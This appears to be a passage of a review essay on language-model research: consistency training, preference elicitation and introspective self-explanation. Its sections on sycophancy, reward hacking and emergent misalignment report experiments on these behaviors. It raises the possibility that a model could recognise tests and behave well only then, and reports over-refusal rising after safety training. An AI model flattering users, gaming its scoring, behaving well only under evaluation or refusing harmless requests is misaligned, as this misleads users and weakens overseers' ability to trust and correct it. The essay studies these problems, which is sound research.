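When the whole conversation fit into the prompt, including it worked much better than ERASE. This didn't work for the news because there was too much text. Including the whole conversation also uses more tokens per question, about 7,300 compared with 1,700 for ERASE, but ERASE uses about 42,000 tokens on each new piece of conversation. ERASE therefore uses fewer tokens overall after about eight questions per piece.

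ERASE keeps its world state outside the network, in sentences that a person can read and correct. The researchers acknowledge that a false article would spread through the store in the same way as a true one. ERASE lends little support to Li's claim that developers can exploit the world models inside language models, because it only requires a model that can compare and rewrite sentences.

### Scoring answers together

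ERASE and REMEDI both leave the model's weights as they were. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled "It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency", want to change the training itself. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, either by how probable the model makes a given correct answer or by a reward for what it writes. If a model gives incompatible answers to two questions, nothing in the score compares them. By self-consistency they mean agreement between answers to related inputs. (An older method of the same name takes a majority vote over several answers to one question.)

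For inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ with answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, they define a consistency function, φ. It uses a relation *R* between the inputs and a relation *S* that should then hold between the answers:

φ = 0 if *R*(*x*₁, *x*₂) implies *S*(*y*₁, *y*₂), and −1 otherwise.

If the inputs are unrelated, the score is 0 whatever the answers are. Developers could add the average of φ to the usual training objective, with a weight that sets how much consistency counts. They could also have the model answer sets of related questions, throw out the sets with inconsistent answers and train it on the rest.

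The paper's example is an invented fact, "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan". If developers train a model to call this true, the model should also call false any statement that contradicts it, such as "the Meiji era occurred during Japan's feudal period". Here *R* means that the two statements contradict each other, and *S* means that the model's two answers contradict each other.

| "Last emperor of modern Japan" | "During the feudal period" | φ |
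|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0 |
| True | True | −1 |
| False | True | 0 |
| False | False | −1 |

The first row is what the developers want, and the second is the failure they want to penalize, where the model has memorized a sentence without its implications. The last row shows a problem with the rule as written, which penalizes a model for correctly answering "false" to both statements. Both are false because other emperors followed Meiji and the Meiji era came after the feudal period. Yet a model that places Meiji in feudal times and rejects the invented fact isn't penalized. Two statements that contradict each other can't both be true, but they can both be false, so *S* should only rule out answering "true" twice.

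That is easy to fix, but it bears on an objection Pres and colleagues anticipate, which is that their framework only moves the difficulty into specifying the right relations. They reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than producing consistent answers, and that language models can do much of the judging. This is plausible for paraphrases, but when a new fact has many implications, somebody still has to find the questions it affects, which is where ERASE failed.

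The larger aim is for a model's answers to rest on an "internally consistent, latent *world state*". The function φ depends only on the answers, so a model could satisfy it on every training pair without such a state, by using a collection of local rules like the ones researchers found in the Othello model. Pres and colleagues hope that training on some kinds of consistency will carry over to others, much as training on some instructions teaches models to follow new ones, but they present this as a possibility, not a result.

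### Sycophancy as inconsistency

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to shift their answers toward the user's opinion, fits the same formula. Here *R* holds when two prompts ask the same thing but reveal different opinions, and *S* requires equivalent answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. In the other prompt, the user suggests 14 and asks whether that is right. A model that answers 7 to the first and agrees with 14 in the second scores −1.

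Requiring identical answers can be too strict, because a user's opinion is sometimes evidence. A doctor's guess about a diagnosis should move a model's estimate somewhat. *BASIL* accounts for this by comparing a model's revised probability with the one Bayes' rule would give from the model's own initial probability.

A more basic problem is that a model scores 0 if it answers 14 to both prompts. A model could also avoid contradictions by never committing to anything. Pres and colleagues accept this and recommend training for consistency together with ordinary objectives that reward helpful, specific answers, or training for it afterward with a limit on how far the model may drift. They also concede that too much consistency could make models rigid, and they want developers to target particular inconsistencies that cause known failures rather than aim for perfect consistency.

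### When consistency training backfires

To test what happens when the starting behavior is bad, Africa and Mani trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, then measured the misbehavior before and after applying one of seven consistency methods. Emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad examples such as risky financial advice leads to broadly harmful behavior, decreased in 72% of runs. Reward hacking, where a model games its scoring, decreased in 63%. Reliance on misleading cues decreased about as often as it increased. Sycophancy decreased in only 25% of runs.

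Two of the methods closely resemble the sycophancy rule in the position paper. They train a model to respond to a prompt that contains the user's opinion as it would to a neutral one, matching either the written answer or the internal representations. These methods increased sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 percentage points on average, although earlier studies had found that they reduce it. The training copies the model's answer to the neutral prompt, whether or not that answer is sycophantic. Africa and Mani explain that the earlier studies started with models that usually answered neutral prompts honestly, while their own models were already sycophantic on those prompts.

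They also tried to explain the results mathematically. Several methods sample *k* answers and keep the one with the highest score *s*, for example the one the model is most confident in. The effect on misalignment depends on η(*s*), the probability that an answer with score *s* is misaligned. Picking the top answer makes misalignment more common if η rises with *s* and rarer if η falls. In the experiments η was nearly flat, and methods that sampled only one answer reduced reward hacking about as much as those that chose among several. Training a model on its own answers, without selecting or scoring them, also reduced reward hacking but left sycophancy almost unchanged. So the reduction in reward hacking may have little to do with consistency, while the increase in sycophancy does seem to come from the consistency methods.

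This is a serious problem for using consistency in place of correct answers, but less so for combining the two. The models were artificial, and the effect nearly vanished in Llama models already given ordinary training on human feedback. Their sycophancy changed by an average of −0.2 points, compared with +19.8 for the versions without that training. Africa and Mani recommend dealing with sycophancy before training for consistency, then testing again afterward.

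Pres and colleagues discuss two further worries in an appendix. First, if people judge consistency from a model's explanations, training may reward explanations that merely sound convincing, so the researchers advise using human feedback sparingly. Second, the framework also covers agreement between what a model does and what it says about itself. Strong pressure toward this agreement might lead a model to develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize when people are testing it and behave well only then.

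They don't consider this decisive, arguing that a model that describes itself reliably should be easier to oversee and might report an intention to deceive. But their argument assumes that the training has produced honest descriptions, and a deceptive model could be consistent across every pair of prompts that developers check. Africa and Mani did not test deceptive models, but they expect deception, like sycophancy, to be a coherent kind of failure, the kind that consistency training made worse.

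## Modeling the user, and teaching a model to describe itself

The right response to many requests depends on the user. Someone who likes to read about tennis may follow the professional tour or may just want a better serve, and a system that recommends articles should suggest different ones in each case. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, which proposes that a language model ask the user questions instead of waiting for a well-written prompt.

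### Letting the model ask

They tested the idea with GPT-4 on three tasks: predicting which online articles a person would want to read, when the person thinks it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of characters the person accepts as email addresses. GPT-4 was given the conversation so far and asked for the most informative next question. Depending on the version, it invented cases for the user to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. After five minutes, GPT-4 used the transcript to estimate how likely the user was to say yes to each new case.

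Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from that. For the article task, two more groups labeled existing articles, which the software picked either at random or to cover a wide range of topics. In all, 388 people took part. The main score was the rise in the probability GPT-4 gave to a person's actual answers, with more credit for an early rise.

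GPT-4's questions beat written prompts in six or seven of ten comparisons, depending on the metric. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three tasks, although the study was too small to establish the difference for the bread task. Participants found answering questions about as demanding as writing a prompt, or less demanding. The advantage of asking questions is modest, and the evidence for it comes from tests of a 2023 model with groups of about 20 to 30 people.

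One participant in the email task wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". In this task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written prompts than with no information, though the difference may be noise. People can apparently recognize what they want in a concrete case without being able to list it beforehand, which is a good reason to ask them about specific cases.

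### Keeping track of what is still uncertain

GPT-4 had no explicit record of what was still unknown about a user. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), a study that Li co-supervised, added one. Its system, OPEN, uses GPT-4 to handle the language and a separate statistical program to track the uncertainty.

GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. The program gives each feature a weight, which is positive if the user likes the feature and negative if not. Its initial estimate of each weight is a bell curve centered on zero. The curve is wider for the features GPT-4 ranked higher, on the assumption that people differ more about these.

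The program then looks for a good question. Each question offers two imaginary articles with two of the ten features each, which makes 990 possible pairs. If *θ* is the list of the user's weights, and *a* and *b* are lists of ones and zeros that mark the features of each article, the program assumes that the user picks *a* with probability

σ(*θ* · *a* − *θ* · *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

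The choice is a coin toss if the two articles have the same total weight and nearly certain if the totals are far apart. The program selects the question *q* with the highest expected information gain,

*H*(*θ*) − E[*H*(*θ* | answer to *q*)],

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E is the average over the possible answers. GPT-4 turns the selected pair into an ordinary question with two sample articles. When the user answers, the program updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule and looks for the next question.

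An exact update is too hard to compute, so the program keeps a collection of imaginary users, each with a full set of weights. After every answer, it gives more probability to the users likely to have given that answer and draws a new collection based on them.

Suppose there are only two imaginary users, and the question compares an article on science and travel with one on politics and travel. Travel appears in both, so it cancels out. The real user picks the science article.

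| | Imaginary user 1 | Imaginary user 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on science | 2 | 0 |
| Weight on politics | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of picking science | σ(2) = 0.88 | σ(−1) = 0.27 |
| Probability before the answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability after the answer | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The 0.77 is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), since the two imaginary users started out equally probable. The predicted chance that the real user will again prefer science to politics rises from 57% to 74%. The expected information gain of this question was about 0.3 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to tell the two imaginary users apart with certainty. If both had been equally likely to pick science, the gain would have been zero.

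Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on pairs of New York Times articles, with about 40 people in each condition. Given the same answers, OPEN's simple formula predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. OPEN's questions were also more useful than comparisons GPT-4 generated on its own. The results were much worse when users saw lists of features without GPT-4's wording, so OPEN needs both the formula and the wording.

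When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons of either kind. OPEN as a whole still did better, but it can't use free-form answers. It also only adds its weights together, so it can't represent someone who enjoys travel writing only when it is about food.

### Finding the one missing fact

Preferences have no agreed correct answers, so it is hard to judge whether a model asked the right question about them. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) therefore uses problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, you can't work out how many are left without knowing how many she had at the start. The model has to pick, from a list, a question whose answer makes the problem solvable.

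The best models of the time, now well out of date, were right more than 80% of the time on school math but only 40% to 50% on logic puzzles and on planning how to stack blocks. The gap is probably partly because the math problems average 3.5 variables, compared with about 38 for logic and 46 for planning. But models also picked the wrong question about problems they could solve when given all the information, so being able to solve a problem isn't enough to identify what is missing from it. In the planning problems, they seldom chose "not sure" even when it was an option.

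These studies show that developers can build a user model that improves predictions, but not that a language model has a coherent model of the user inside it. OPEN's user model is a set of weights in a separate program, and a person can read those weights and the degree of certainty the program assigns to each. In the 2023 study, the user model was a transcript that GPT-4 reread for each prediction. The researchers didn't look for the user's preferences in GPT-4's internal representations, as Li and colleagues had looked for the contents of beakers in T5. If anything, the fact that GPT-4 did worse than a formula with ten weights suggests that it either had a poor model of the user or made poor use of a good one.

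### Training a model to explain itself

Li's work on language models as models of themselves returns to their internal processing. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe that processing more accurately. They used existing interpretability tools to get the correct answers for training, which covered three kinds of explanation.

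The first is what a feature means. A feature here is a direction in a model's internal representations that is active on some kinds of text, such as names of cities. Existing tools extract thousands of features and label each one based on the text that activates it. The researchers inserted a feature into the model's input as if it were a word and trained the model to produce the label.

For the second kind, the model predicts the result of activation patching. It reads "Paris is the capital of" and has to predict how its output would change if part of its representation came from "Rome is the capital of". The researchers did the patching to get the correct answer. For the third kind, the model reads a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and has to predict what it would answer without the hint. The researchers got the correct answer by removing the hint and running the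 model again.

They use the term "privileged access" for a model's ability to explain itself better than another model can. To measure it, they trained two open 8-billion-parameter models to explain themselves and each other. The table shows how often the explanations were exactly right.

| Model explained | What it had to predict | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
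| Qwen3-8B | Result of patching | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer without the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Result of patching | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer without the hint | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Before this training, Qwen got only 5.0% of the patching questions and 8.9% of the hint questions about itself right.

The results for features suggest that an explainer needs representations similar to those of the model it explains, but doesn't have to be the same model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when explaining its own features, and Qwen scored 70.3 on the same features. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77.0, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training to follow instructions scored 77.1. A Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' representations.

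The patching result also has a simpler explanation than the model inspecting the representation. When the researchers trained Qwen without the copied representation, it still got 59.9% right, more than Llama got with it. Qwen's answers probably depended mostly on how it tends to complete such sentences.

### Correcting a model by talking to it

Li sets out the larger plan in *Introspective Interpretability*, an essay from February 2026. If a model diagnoses a patient with acid reflux, Li would like the doctor to be able to ask the model why and get a true answer, without special tools.

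Li calls a model introspective if it meets three conditions. The first, self-consistency, is that the model describes itself accurately. A model that leans toward whatever diagnosis the user suggests should describe itself that way. The second, causality, is that changing the model's behavior changes its self-description, and vice versa. Training a model to describe itself as ignoring users' suggestions should make it ignore them more. The third, privileged access, is that the model explains itself better than another model could with the same training, computing resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

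The causal link would make such a model steerable. A user could read an explanation, object to part of it and tell the model, in Li's example, "please do not use the user's gender features going forward". Li acknowledges that people can already put such a request in a prompt, but nothing guarantees that the model's processing changes accordingly. Li expects training in both directions to make this more reliable.

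Li acknowledges that the evidence is early and comes from narrow tasks. Li also notes that training a model to explain itself can change its behavior, so that the explanations it learned from are no longer true. The 2026 experiments avoided this problem by having a newly trained copy explain the original, unchanged model. Li adds that it may be impossible to enforce causality for every kind of change, and doesn't expect introspection to replace other interpretability methods, which would still have to supply training data and check the results.

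Skeptics can point out that a correct self-report doesn't require introspection. A person who is asked "Would you say that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" can answer by thinking about Australia, without examining their beliefs. Similarly, Qwen can predict what it would answer without the hint by working out the answer to the question. Li's definition of privileged access is meant to rule this out, because a second model with equal resources could run the first one and observe the result. But in the hint experiment, Llama couldn't run Qwen, so Qwen's 83.4%, compared with Llama's 58.1%, may come only from answering the question again. Feature descriptions are harder to produce this way, but closely related models gave those equally well.

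### Explanations that follow a change in behavior

Two studies from June 2026 examine outdated explanations and the link between a model's words and its behavior. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of explanations of its original behavior, while a second part of the training kept its behavior close to the original. The behavior still drifted somewhat, so some explanations became false. The tasks were the hint questions, moral judgments of stories told in the first or third person, and refusals that depend on the user's claimed role.

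Where the explanations the model had learned conflicted with its current behavior, the explanations it gave matched that behavior in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on the three tasks, though one would expect it to repeat what it had learned. Without the part of the training that limited drift, its explanations fit the original model better than the current one.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to answer nonsense questions about invented subjects, with no explanations. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from these questions 90.5% of the time. A model that hadn't learned the nonsense answers did no better than chance.

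These results are hard to explain if the model merely memorized which explanations go with which questions. They are compatible with the same computation producing both the answer and the explanation. Guo and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they patched internal representations at different places in the network. The effects on answers and the effects on explanations had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the limit on drift.

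A shared cause for a model's reports and its behavior is enough for some purposes. For example, if the reports change along with the behavior, developers can use them to detect that later training has made the model more sycophantic. But a shared cause doesn't mean that the model has examined how it reached its answer. Guo and colleagues use "introspection" only for reports that match behavior, and they don't claim that models are aware of their own thinking.

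### Making rules and behavior agree

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) applied the consistency function from the position paper. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe how it handles a type of request, such as one that invites discrimination, and separately had it respond to a request of that type. A jury of language models, each told to follow a different ethical theory, judged whether the response complied with the stated rule. Using these verdicts as a reward, the researchers could train the explanations to fit the behavior, the behavior to fit the explanations, or both at once.

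To test the rules, they had Gemini, a model from Google, read each one and write requests that Llama should refuse if the rule was true. Llama originally refused 36% of them. After explanation training, it refused 92%, while still granting 99% of the requests it should grant under its rules. In a separate run, behavior training cut the share of successful attacks on HarmBench, a test made of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%. When both explanations and behavior were trained at once, Llama refused 91% of the requests it should refuse, and 3.5% of the HarmBench attacks succeeded.

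Behavior training also had drawbacks. Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%, and Gemini was worse at predicting Llama's refusals when it saw Llama's stated rules than when it didn't. The researchers trained a comparison model by rewarding good responses without showing the judge any rule. It did slightly better than the behavior-trained model on the requests that Gemini wrote, so the stated rule added nothing on that measure.

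The explanation result is stronger, but it is evidence that the model's rules are accurate, not that the model has privileged access to itself. The study compared Llama only with differently trained versions of itself, so another model that studied the same refusals might have written equally good rules. The reward also encouraged uninformative rules. In early attempts, models tended to report that they follow the principle "be safe" everywhere, which fits almost any behavior, and the researchers had to add other rewards and constraints to prevent this. They didn't test the rules on requests designed to trick the model, and they expect the method to miss rare behavior.

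Neither study tested steering by conversation. Pres and colleagues changed Llama's behavior with further training, whereas the user in Li's essay would change a model's behavior just by asking it to.
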